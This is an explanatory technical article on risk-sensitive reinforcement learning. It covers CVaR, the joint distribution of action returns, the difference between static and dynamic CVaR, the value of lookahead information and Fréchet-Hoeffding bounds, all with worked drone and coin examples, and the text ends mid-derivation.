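# Risk-sensitive control and the joint distribution of action returns

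## Returns, tail risk and the joint distribution across actions

Risk-sensitive control is the design of automatic decision-makers that account for how bad their bad outcomes can be, as well as how well they do on average. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that makes a sequence of choices) learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The joint distribution of action returns describes how the results of the agent's available actions would vary together under the same chance events, such as a gust of wind that would hit a drone whichever way it turned. Standard methods don't model this joint distribution. A series of papers from Purdue University has developed the idea since 2025, and the earliest paper suggested that it could make control safer.

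### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position and battery level of a delivery drone, and picks an action, such as a heading. The environment then produces a numerical reward (higher is better) and a next state. The probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions.

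The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

An action's return is the discounted total reward the agent collects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps later adds about 60 to the return. The return is random because winds, demand and breakdowns vary from one attempt to the next. Classical reinforcement learning estimates only the mean return, called the action's "value", and selects the action with the highest value.

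Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities of all the possible returns. The idea is nearly as old as the field's basic equations, but its modern form dates from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, who built a learning agent on it and obtained state-of-the-art scores on a number of Atari games. Their method rests on a recursion:

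$$Z(x,a) \stackrel{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

Here $x$ and $a$ are the current state and action, and $X'$ and $A'$ are the next ones. The $D$ over the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. An agent can therefore use its estimate of the returns from the next state to improve its estimate of the returns from this one.

To make an agent that learns a return distribution risk-sensitive, a designer has to choose a summary of the distribution other than the mean for the agent to maximise. The greedy policies that Bellemare and colleagues analysed still maximise the mean. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents with a separately trained policy that also learn the distribution but take its average when they update the policy. Sony's Gran Turismo racing agent used a method of this kind.

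### Tail risk

The most common such summary is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level $\alpha$ it is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes.

Suppose the drone can fly along the coast or inland, and ten wind conditions are equally likely. The coastal route returns −10, 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 10 across these conditions. The inland route returns 4 in five conditions and 6 in the other five. Both routes have a mean of 5, so maximising expected return doesn't favour either. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the coastal route's CVaR is −4, the mean of the worst fifth of its returns (−10 and 2). The inland route's CVaR is 4, so a controller that maximises CVaR flies inland.

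The level $\alpha$ sets how cautious the controller is. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives CVaR as the mean at $\alpha = 1$ and the worst possible outcome at $\alpha = 0$. For the coastal route, the worst possible outcome is −10.

Two details trip people up in practice. One is what to do when the worst $\alpha$ fraction ends partway through an outcome. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the coastal tail contains all of the −10 (probability 0.10) and half of the 2 (probability 0.05 out of 0.10), so CVaR is $(0.10 \times -10 + 0.05 \times 2)/0.15 = -6$. A program that simply averages every outcome at or below the 15% quantile, which here is 2, gets −4. A formula that handles both smooth and lumpy distributions appears in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026):

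$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - X)_+\big]\right\}$$

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For the coastal route at $\alpha = 0.15$, the best $\eta$ is 2, and the expression equals $2 - 1.2/0.15 = -6$, as it should.

The formula is adapted from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which uses a different convention. That paper is about financial portfolios, so it measures losses, where lower is better, and sets the level at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Its 0.95 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.05$ here, with the sign reversed. If "CVaR at 0.95" is mistakenly read as $\alpha = 0.95$, a controller meant to be very cautious will barely differ from one that maximises the average return.

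The calculations so far treated each route separately. We can't tell from the two lists of returns whether the wind that ruins the coastal flight is also one of the five in which the inland flight does worse. The coast is 14 points behind in that wind if it is, and 16 points behind if it isn't. To know which, we need the joint distribution of the two returns.

### Two coins and three couplings

A smaller example makes the definitions exact. Let actions A and B each pay 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let the task end there, so that the payoff is the whole return. The probabilities of A's payoffs, considered without B, are A's marginal distribution, and B has a marginal distribution of its own. The joint distribution gives the probability of every pair of payoffs. Any joint distribution that has the required marginals is a coupling of them, and the two fair coins have many:

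| | Identical payoffs | Independent payoffs | Opposite payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A pays 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only B pays 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both pay 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability that A pays more than B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In every column, each coin pays 1 with probability 1/2, so the probability $p$ that both coins pay 1 determines the coupling. The marginals allow any $p$ from 0 to 1/2. The correlation is $4p - 1$, and A beats B with probability $1/2 - p$.

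The last row of the table gives the probability of superiority, which is the probability that one action's return exceeds another's under the same chance events. Equivalently, it is the probability that the return gap, the first return minus the second, is positive. The gap is always 0 when the payoffs are identical and either +1 or −1 when they are opposite. Its mean is 0 in all three columns because the mean of a difference depends only on the two separate means, but the rest of its distribution changes with the coupling.

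The opposite-payoff coin comes from Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi (2026), in *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments*. They use it to show that an ordinary Markov decision process specifies the probabilities of rewards and next states only for each action separately, so two environments can have all the same probabilities and still differ in how often A beats B.

The outcomes of both actions are well defined, even though the agent takes only one, because the randomness is exogenous, meaning that it comes from chance events the agent's action does not influence. Kaya and colleagues write each action's reward and next state as fixed functions of the state, the action and a shared random draw $U$. One draw of $U$ then determines what every available action would produce. An outcome table lists the resulting reward and next state for each action.

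An example from the same group's earlier work shows the simplest case of such a table. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and can step left or right by 1. Wind, if it blows, also pushes the agent 1 to the left. The two actions lead to −1 and +1 without wind, and to −2 and 0 with it. Each landing place is uncertain, but the distance between them is always 2 because the same wind would have blown in either case. A market movement or a system-wide delay in a computer network can have the same effect as the wind.

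An outcome table covers one step, but a return adds up rewards over many, so a joint return distribution also needs an assumption about whether the alternatives share randomness in later steps. In the 2026 formulation, alternatives that are later in the same state share a newly drawn table, while those in different states have independent tables. This modelling choice could well be wrong for a drone problem in which one storm covers the whole region.

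We cannot recover the coupling from data on single actions. A log of a million payoffs from coin A and a million from coin B, recorded on separate occasions, is equally consistent with all three columns of the table. We can distinguish them with a simulator that can replay the same random draw under a different action.

### Other things called "joint"

The word has at least two other uses in this literature, and one is easy to confuse with the coin example. An agent with little data is uncertain about what its actions are worth, and its beliefs about different actions can be correlated. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) studies this case with a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks from the same few actions. In this bandit, the result of trying one action can change what the agent should believe about the others. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large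 Action Spaces* (2024) describes the problem with ignoring these correlations. If the model gives every action its own separate parameter, the agent's belief about an action missing from the data stays where the designer set it, however much the agent has learned about similar actions.

Coins again show the difference. Suppose a mint makes coins in pairs, and the two coins in a pair have the same probability of paying 1, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Given that probability, the tosses are independent. Before any toss, each coin pays 1 with probability one half, as before. If coin A then pays 1, the probability that B pays 1 on its next toss rises to 0.82. Someone who recorded the first toss of both coins across many pairs would find a correlation of 0.64 and might attribute it to a shared gust of wind. But after a few hundred tosses of one pair, the agent knows the bias and can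 learn nothing more about B's next toss from A's. With the opposite-payoff coins, the dependence remains after any number of tosses.

Bellemare and colleagues made the same distinction for single actions when they stressed that their return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. More data reduces the uncertainty but not the randomness. A controller may need both kinds of joint distribution, but they require different data and have different uses. An agent can use correlated beliefs to decide which action is worth trying next, and coupled returns to determine how the alternatives would have compared on the same occasion.

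Multivariate distributional reinforcement learning, another separate subject, concerns several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy use, that a single executed action yields together. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) worked out its theory in *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, and Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) took the subject further in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

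### Where the safety suggestion comes from

The proposal to learn returns jointly across actions and the suggestion that this would help with safety both come from *Beyond Marginals*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi. They observed that existing distributional methods learn each action's return distribution separately, and argued that this throws away information whenever the actions share their randomness. They end their abstract by saying that joint distributions "can support safer, more sample-efficient control", where sample-efficient means learning from less experience.

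The wording is weaker later in the paper. After the experiments, the authors mention "possibly safer" policies as one use of what they had learned, and they describe safer exploration in the conclusion as a promising direction for future research.

The experiments fit the weaker wording. The authors checked that their algorithm recovered the means and correlations of the returns in two small problems with known dependence, one of them a three-by-three grid with a shared gust of wind. They then trained a neural network on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on the Atari game Pong, and showed the joint distributions it had learned for a few selected states.

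The most suggestive pictures come from Pong. While the ball travels towards the opponent, the returns of the different actions are almost uncorrelated. When the ball has nearly reached the agent and the paddle is out of position, some pairs of actions have clear positive correlations and others clear negative ones, because some moves will now concede the point. Once the agent has hit a winning shot, all the returns are perfectly correlated, since nothing it does can change the score. A controller could slow down or ask for help when it detects the mix of positive and negative correlations, but Kaya and colleagues did not build one. Their agent chose the action with the highest mean return, as an ordinary agent would, and they did not measure how often bad outcomes occurred.

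Anyone building such a controller, or judging a claim about one, needs to ask whether the decision depends on the joint distribution and, if so, whether anyone has shown that using it leads to fewer crashes, losses or other bad outcomes than using only the marginals. Often the decision does not depend on it. Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes* that when the agent executes a single action, the marginals already determine the distribution of the return it will get. Dependence matters when the agent compares actions with one another or divides something among several at once. The drone that picks its route by CVaR, for example, flies inland under every possible coupling of the two lists.

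## Which risks depend on how action returns move together

How the routes' returns are coupled cannot change the drone's choice, because each route's CVaR depends only on that route's own list of returns. The same argument covers most objectives in risk-sensitive control, so a designer should check whether it applies before collecting joint data.

### One executed action

Let $Z_a$ be the return of action $a$, and let $F_a(z) = P(Z_a \le z)$ describe its marginal distribution. A risk measure $\rho$ is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the quantity measured, so it assigns the same value to two returns with the same distribution. The mean, the variance, CVaR and the probability of falling below a failure threshold are all law-invariant.

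If the agent executes action $a$, it receives $Z_a$, and $\rho(Z_a)$ depends only on $F_a$. By definition, every coupling of the marginals preserves $F_a$, so each action's score and the ranking of the actions are the same under every coupling.

It extends to an agent that randomises. Suppose the agent picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, using its own random numbers. Writing $A$ for the action it happens to pick, we get

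$$P(Z_A \le z) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, P(Z_a \le z \mid A = a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, F_a(z).$$

The second equality holds because the agent's random numbers are independent of the wind, so its choice of $a$ gives no information about how well $a$ will turn out. The return's distribution is therefore a mixture of the marginals, with no term for how the actions' returns vary together. Kaya and colleagues, who developed the joint approach, derive the same formula in their August 2026 paper on control and accept that the usual variance and CVaR objectives need only marginals.

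A mixture has to be scored as a whole, though. If the drone tosses a fair coin to choose its route, the worst tenth of its returns consists of the coastal −10 and the coastal 2, each with probability 0.05, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −4. Averaging the two routes' separate CVaRs (−10 and 4) would give −3. The CVaR formula from earlier, with its auxiliary number now called $c$, shows which way the error goes:

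$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z] = \max_c \left\{ c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - Z, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

For any fixed $c$, the expression in braces for a mixture is the average of the expressions for its parts. Each part's expression is at least as high at its own best $c$, so a mixture's CVaR is never above the average of the separate CVaRs. Therefore, in a single decision, randomising can't give a higher CVaR than the action with the highest CVaR.

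All of this assumes the return distributions are known exactly. An agent with little data may estimate the difference between two actions' returns more precisely if it has tried both under the same random draws. That is a reason to use paired samples in learning, but it doesn't make the objective depend on the coupling.

### Sequences of actions

Over many steps, a policy may use everything the agent has seen so far, which we can call the history $h_t$. The probability of a whole run of states, actions and rewards is

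$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probability of a run depends only on how the agent chooses its actions and on the outcome probabilities of the actions it executes. At each step, the environment draws a table with an outcome for every action, but only the entry for the agent's action affects what follows. Two environments with the same single-action probabilities therefore give every policy the same distribution of runs, and so of returns. A policy that is best for a law-invariant measure in one environment is also best in the other, however long the task and however good the agent's memory.

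The product formula assumes that the agent chooses before it learns anything about the current table, and that each table is independent of earlier ones given the state. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

The marginal distribution for one action must be a joint distribution over that action's reward and next state. If a gust both drains the drone's battery and pushes it off course, a simulator that draws the energy use and the new position separately will underestimate how often very bad flights happen. This dependence is within one action's outcome, and an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it.

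### Controlling CVaR from marginals

Knowing that the marginals suffice isn't enough to compute the best policy. An agent can optimize the mean knowing only its current state, but to optimize CVaR it also needs to know how much reward it has collected.

To see why, split the return into the first reward and the rest, $Z = R_0 + \gamma Z'$. The shortfall below the target $c$ in the CVaR formula becomes

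$$\max(c - Z, 0) = \gamma \max\!\left(\frac{c - R_0}{\gamma} - Z',\, 0\right).$$

After the first reward, $R_0$, the agent faces the same kind of problem with a new target, $(c - R_0)/\gamma$, so the best next action can depend on the reward received so far.

Suppose the drone's delivery has two legs, with no discounting. The first leg pays 10 with a tailwind (probability 0.8) and 0 with a headwind (probability 0.2). On the second leg the drone can take a safe route that pays 4 or a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The wind on the first leg has no bearing on the second. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the four possible policies do as follows:

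| After a tailwind | After a headwind | CVaR at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 7.33 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 6.67 |
| Gamble | Safe | 6.00 |
| Safe | Gamble | 8.67 |

The best policy has a target of $c = 14$. After a tailwind the drone needs 4 more points, so it takes the safe route, which earns exactly 4. After a headwind it needs 14 more, which neither route can earn. Every extra point then reduces the shortfall equally, so the drone takes the gamble, which has the higher mean. A drone that tracks its position but not its earnings can't follow this policy. The policy may surprise anyone who expects a cautious controller to become more careful after bad luck.

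Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, turn this idea into a general method. They add to the state a number they call the stock, which Bäuerle and Ott had introduced in 2011 for the CVaR problem. It starts at a chosen value $c_0$ and changes with each reward $r$ according to

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{c_{\text{old}} + r}{\gamma}.$$

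The stock is the remaining target with its sign reversed, so a target of 14 is a starting stock of −14. For every combination of state and stock, the method stores a distribution of the future return $G$. It then repeatedly picks the action that gives the highest expected value of $\min(\text{stock} + G, 0)$, which means the smallest expected shortfall, and updates the stored distributions to match. At the end, the designer tries a grid of starting stocks and keeps the one that maximises

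$$-c_0 + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(c_0 + G, 0)\big].$$

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the resulting CVaR can be made as close to optimal as the designer wants. They leave the grid's range to be chosen for each problem. Very small values of $\alpha$ also require more precision, because the formula divides the expected shortfall by $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ any error in the expected shortfall is multiplied by 20.

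In tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, the method works for any objective that meets two conditions. First, if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all returns by the discount factor must not reverse a preference. For discounted tasks with no fixed end, the guarantee also requires that a small change in the return distribution cause only a proportionately small change in the score. CVaR meets all three conditions.

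The probability of clearing a threshold fails the last condition, which matters when the goal is to minimise a failure probability. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. The objective is the probability that the return is above zero. Waiting once doesn't lower that probability if the agent takes the reward later, so a planner that assumes good behaviour later can choose to wait at every step and never collect the reward. This problem disappears when the task has a fixed end.

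They also built a neural-network version. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores when they changed its starting stock. Neither this agent nor the exact method uses information about how the returns of different actions vary together.

### Static and dynamic CVaR

So far CVaR has meant static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole return as seen from the start of the task. The best policy under static CVaR can look wrong halfway through. In the two-leg example, the best policy takes the gamble after a headwind. But if the drone then calculated the CVaR of the second leg alone, the safe route would score 4 and the gamble 0, so it would switch to the safe route. A drone that replans this way at every step always takes the safe route, and its static CVaR is 7.33 instead of 8.67.

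Dynamic CVaR avoids the inconsistency by applying the measure at every step to the next reward plus the value of what follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V(S')\big].$$

Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step, needs no stock and chooses the safe route on the second leg in both cases. But its value generally differs from the CVaR of the return, and it can be far more cautious than its nominal level. For example, taking the worst 30% at each of two steps can mean concentrating on the worst 9% of runs. The designer chooses which version to use, and anyone who claims that a controller "maximises CVaR" should specify which one they mean. Neither version needs the joint distribution, because each is calculated from the reward and next state of one executed action at a time.

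Another problem with static CVaR is that a popular way of computing it is wrong. The stock is awkward to add to the state because it is a continuous number with no natural bounds, so in 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method treats CVaR as a game against an imaginary opponent who shifts probability towards bad next states, within a limit set by $\alpha$. Each next state then gets its own risk level. Many later algorithms used this decomposition.

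Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a dynamic program for CVaR can compute the wrong optimal value however finely it divides up the risk levels. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the sure payment gives a CVaR of 0. With the gamble, the worst half of outcomes contains every −50 (probability 0.2) and some of the 10s (probability 0.3), so the CVaR is $(-10 + 3)/0.5 = -14$. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

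The algorithm gets the order of moves wrong. Let $\zeta$ be the weight that the opponent puts on state 1. The sure payment is worth $10 - 10\zeta$, and the gamble is worth the larger of $10 - 60\zeta$ and $90\zeta - 50$. In reality, the agent commits to a policy first and the opponent responds with the worst $\zeta$ for it, which gives 0 for the sure payment and −14 for the gamble. In the algorithm, the opponent picks $\zeta$ first and the agent responds with the better action for that $\zeta$. The opponent's best choice is $\zeta = 0.6$, where both actions are worth 4. A real agent cannot respond to $\zeta$, because the opponent is imaginary. Since the actions tie, a program that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble reports a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose true CVaR is −14.

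Hau and colleagues found that the decomposition still works for evaluating a policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and that methods based on accumulated reward are unaffected. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* shows that when a policy's actions depend on the running risk level, the computed value is an upper bound on its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In some problems, no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level, and the paper recommends training a separate policy for each level of interest. An easy safeguard is to run the finished policy many times and calculate CVaR from the returns it gets.

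These difficulties come from spreading one risk budget over time. A joint distribution across actions would not solve any of them.

### When the joint distribution does matter

The proof assumed that the agent executes one action, that the score depends only on that action's return, that the agent knows nothing about the chance event when it chooses, and that a new chance event occurs at the next step. If any of these assumptions is false, the coupling can matter.

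When several actions take effect together, the quantity at risk is a combination of their returns. A company that splits its parcels evenly between two routes cares whether the same wind can disrupt both. Similarly, an operator with a backup system cares whether it would fail at the same time as the main one.

Some objectives, such as regret and counterfactual harm, compare the chosen action with one the agent didn't take. Kaya and colleagues (March 2026) list the distribution of the return gap, its quantiles, its CVaR and the probability of superiority as quantities that the marginal return distributions don't determine. The probability of superiority is the probability that one action's return exceeds another's. It differs from the "superiority" that Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*,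 which is a random quantity with its own distribution.

The two fair coins show how the same marginals can leave one objective fixed and move another:

| | Identical payoffs | Independent payoffs | Opposite payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the chosen coin at α = 0.75 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the other coin would have paid more | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Mean payoff if the agent sees both outcomes first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
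| CVaR at α = 0.75 if the agent sees both outcomes first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The difference between the columns doesn't matter to an agent that must choose blindly. An agent that can look first gets 1 unless both coins return 0, which happens with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 0, depending on the column. In that case, even CVaR depends on the coupling.

The second and third rows are closely related. The better of two payoffs equals the first payoff plus whatever the second would have added:

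$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A, B)] = \mathbb{E}[A] + \mathbb{E}[\max(B - A, 0)].$$

For the coins, the last term is the probability that B's return is higher than A's. So the value of looking first equals the average regret of an agent that picks A without looking.

### Seeing the chance event before acting

Traffic reports, posted prices and short-range forecasts give an agent some information about the current chance event before it chooses an action. The agent's choice is then no longer independent of the actions' returns, so the mixture formula fails.

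In the ten-wind drone problem, the value of a perfect forecast depends on how the two routes' returns move together. Without a forecast, either route has a mean of 5, and the inland route has a CVaR of 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$. If the inland route does worse in the same five winds that are worst for the coast, a drone with the forecast averages 6.6 and its CVaR stays at 4. If the inland route does better in those winds, the drone averages 7.2 and its CVaR rises to 6. These are the extremes over all couplings. A buyer who cares only about the tail would gain nothing from the forecast in the first case and 2 points in the second, and couldn't tell from the marginals which case applies.

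In sequential problems, the change shows up as a reversal in the recursion for the value of a state. An ordinary agent takes the best of several averages. An agent that sees all the immediate rewards before acting gets the average of the best:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big\{ R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(S'_a)] \big\}\Big].$$

Merlis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information*, proved this equation for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps and built learning algorithms on it. The outer expectation is over the joint distribution of all the actions' rewards, which may depend on one another. By contrast, Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, note that without advance information, the transition probabilities and mean rewards are enough to find the best expected return.

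One of Merlis's examples shows how large the gain can be. At each of $H$ steps, the agent can wait or take one of $A - 1$ other actions, each of which ends the game and has probability $1/((A-1)H)$ of giving a reward of 1. With 11 actions and 10 steps, an agent that can't look ahead gets the reward with probability 0.01. An agent that sees the rewards before acting waits until some action would give 1. If the rewards are independent, it has 100 chances and succeeds with probability 0.63.

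The size of that gain depends on how the actions' returns are coupled. If the ten actions always succeed or fail together, the agent has only ten distinct chances, and the probability of winning falls to about 0.10. If no two of them ever succeed at the same step, it is about 0.65. An advance look therefore multiplies the probability of winning by about 10 in the first case and about 65 in the second, although each action's own probability of success is 0.01 in both.

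Merlis, Baudry and Perchet asked how much advance information about rewards could be worth at most, given the mean rewards. The extreme case is a "long-shot" reward, which is very large but very unlikely. They suggest using these upper limits to decide whether advance information is worth its price.

An agent can often act on a forecast without special methods. If the drone has a wind gauge, the designer can include the reading in the state. Given the state and the reading, each route again has an ordinary marginal distribution, and the proof applies to the choice between them. The probabilities of the different readings now capture the dependence between actions. For example, both routes do well together when the gauge shows a tailwind that helps both. The drawback is that the number of states can grow quickly. Merlis points out that if the agent sees a yes-or-no payoff for each of $A$ actions,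 every original state turns into $2^A$ states. The learning algorithms avoid this by storing the complete lists of rewards that the agent has seen and averaging over them, which preserves the dependence.

*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) studied agents that see the state each possible sequence of actions would lead to. Finding the best policy is tractable when agents see one step ahead, but NP-hard when they see two or more, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem with two or more steps remains NP-hard for every fixed discount factor. They also showed that, for any fixed number of steps, an algorithm that plans with a random sample of outcome tables gets close to the best policy in polynomial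 time. On a benchmark about storing energy from a wind farm, it did substantially better than the earlier method.

Two common ways of planning with forecasts can fail badly. Model predictive control plans as far as the forecast reaches, takes one action, then gets a new forecast and plans again. The other approach follows each forecast for a block of fixed length before using a new one. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (Merlis, 2026) gives simple problems in which both fail. In one, the agent passes through a starting state and then enters a tree with a small chance of a reward at each leaf. With two actions and ten steps of lookahead, the best policy has a value above 1/2, while every policy with a fixed block length gets at most 1/16, because it looks for the rewards when the agent is deep in the tree and can no longer reach most of them.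 Merlis proposes letting the block length depend on the state. This method is tractable and solves the example.

A builder should check how such planners model the dependence between action returns. Pla and colleagues draw the outcome for each state and action independently when they generate a table. For the two coins, assuming independence gives a value of 0.75 for looking first in all three columns, which is 0.25 too high when the payoffs are identical and 0.25 too low when they are opposite. If one wind affects every action, each of the planner's tables should apply the same wind to all of them.

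### Chance events that persist

A storm may last through the whole flight, so a rough first leg is evidence of a rough second leg. The returns of different actions are linked here too, and the agent can use this link even though it executes one action at a time.

Suppose one hidden draw fixes each coin's payoff at 0 or 1 for two rounds. The agent picks a coin, sees its payoff, and picks again. A sensible policy is to stay with a coin that paid 1 and switch from a coin that paid 0. The first round is worth 0.5 on average. If the first coin paid 1, it will pay 1 again. If it paid 0, the other coin pays 1 with probability 0 when the payoffs are identical, 1/2 when they are independent, and 1 when they are opposite. The average total is therefore 1, 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the coupling, even though the first-round marginals are the same in all three cases.

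It matters, however, in a way that standard methods already handle. The hidden draw is part of the state, and the agent can't see it directly. Problems of this type are partially observable Markov decision processes. The agent keeps a belief $b(u)$, the probability of each possible value $u$ of the hidden draw, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every result. The return of the next action, if the agent then follows a given policy, has the distribution

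$$P(Z_a \le z \mid b) = \sum_u b(u)\, P(Z_a \le z \mid u).$$

This is a marginal distribution for one action, given the belief. If we treat the belief as part of the state, the next outcome depends on the past only through that state, so the earlier proof applies. A drone that estimates the storm's strength and includes the estimate in its state needs no separate model of joint returns.

This case also needs only ordinary data. Because the hidden draw persists, we can estimate how often coin B succeeds after coin A has failed from a log of runs in which the agent tried A and then B. That is enough to tell the three couplings apart, without the replayable simulator that fresh draws require. Kaya and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend partially observable models when the agent must infer hidden variables from ordinary experience, and reserve their own framework for environments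 that can be queried for several actions at once. Correlated beliefs about action values are similar, except that the hidden quantity is a fixed fact about the environment.

### Which objectives need the joint distribution

Throughout the table, the designer is assumed to know the marginals exactly. Unless otherwise noted, the agent acts without advance information and each step has a fresh chance event.

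| Objective | Joint distribution across actions needed? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance or CVaR of one executed action's return | No | Depends on one marginal |
| Probability that the executed action fails | No | Depends on one marginal |
| Any of these for a randomised policy | No | The return is a mixture of marginals |
| Static CVaR over many steps | No | The agent must track accumulated reward |
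| Dynamic CVaR over many steps | No | Uses one action's reward and next state at each step |
| Mean return gap between two actions | No | Difference of two means |
| Variance or CVaR of the return gap | Yes | The gap combines two returns |
| Probability of superiority | Yes | Compares returns under the same chance event |
| Average regret against the best action in hindsight | Yes | Contains the mean of a maximum |
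| Counterfactual harm relative to a default action | Yes | Compares with an action not taken |
| Mean return when several actions share a budget | No | Weighted average of means |
| Variance or CVaR when several actions share a budget | Yes | Includes how their returns vary together |
| Probability that an action and its backup both fail | Yes | Joint event |
| Choice of one action after a forecast | No | The forecast must be part of the state |
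| Value of seeing all outcomes before acting | Yes | Mean of a maximum |
| Best policy when a chance event persists | No | The agent needs a model of the hidden event, which it can learn from ordinary runs |

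## Where joint outcome data can come from

A designer needs to know the joint distribution of two routes' returns to score one as a backup for the other or to score the gap between them. Ordinary experience doesn't provide this distribution, because the agent sees only the outcome of the action it takes.

### Two actions that each fail 10% of the time

Suppose the drone's coastal and inland routes each fail on 10% of days, and let $p$ be the probability that both would fail on the same day. The marginals then fix everything except $p$:

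| | Inland fails | Inland succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast fails | $p$ | $0.1 - p$ | 0.1 |
| Coast succeeds | $0.1 - p$ | $0.8 + p$ | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so $p$ can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If the failures are independent, $p$ is 0.01. When the coastal route fails, the inland route also fails with probability $p/0.1$, so the inland route could work as a backup every time, never, or anything in between.

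As with the coins, the drone's log can't narrow this range. A day on either route adds a failure with probability 0.1 and a success with probability 0.9, whatever the value of $p$, so the probability of the whole log doesn't contain $p$. Tossing a coin each morning to choose the route would give cleaner estimates of the two failure rates but no information about $p$. (Storms that last for days are an exception, as with the coins whose hidden draw persisted.)

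Clinical trials have the same limitation. In an example from *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025), Alice receives a treatment and recovers, and no experiment can show whether she would have recovered without it. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that experiments can't identify the joint distribution of treated and untreated outcomes without a further assumption. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means the treatment never harms anyone.

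### Bounds from the marginals

The range from 0 to 0.1 is a case of the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. If two events have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p_A,\, p_B).$$

Two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens, and they must sometimes happen together if their probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, two actions that each fail 60% of the time must fail together at least 20% of the time.

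The bounds cover whole return distributions if we take the events to be $Z_A \le x$ and $Z_B \le y$:

$$\max(0,\; F_A(x) + F_B(y) - 1) \;\le\; P(Z_A \le x,\, Z_B \le y) \;\le\; \min(F_A(x),\, F_B(y)).$$

The joint distribution is at its upper bound everywhere when A's best outcomes coincide with B's best, and at its lower bound when A's best coincide with B's worst. With three or more actions, there may be no coupling that puts every pair at its lower bound. For example, three fair coins can't all have payoffs opposite to each other.

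The Makarov bounds do the same job for the return gap. If $Z_A \le x$ and $Z_B \ge x - d$, then the gap $Z_A - Z_B$ is at most $d$. The probability of that combination is at least $F_A(x) - P(Z_B < x - d)$. Choosing the most informative $x$ gives the lower bound, and the mirror-image argument gives the upper one:

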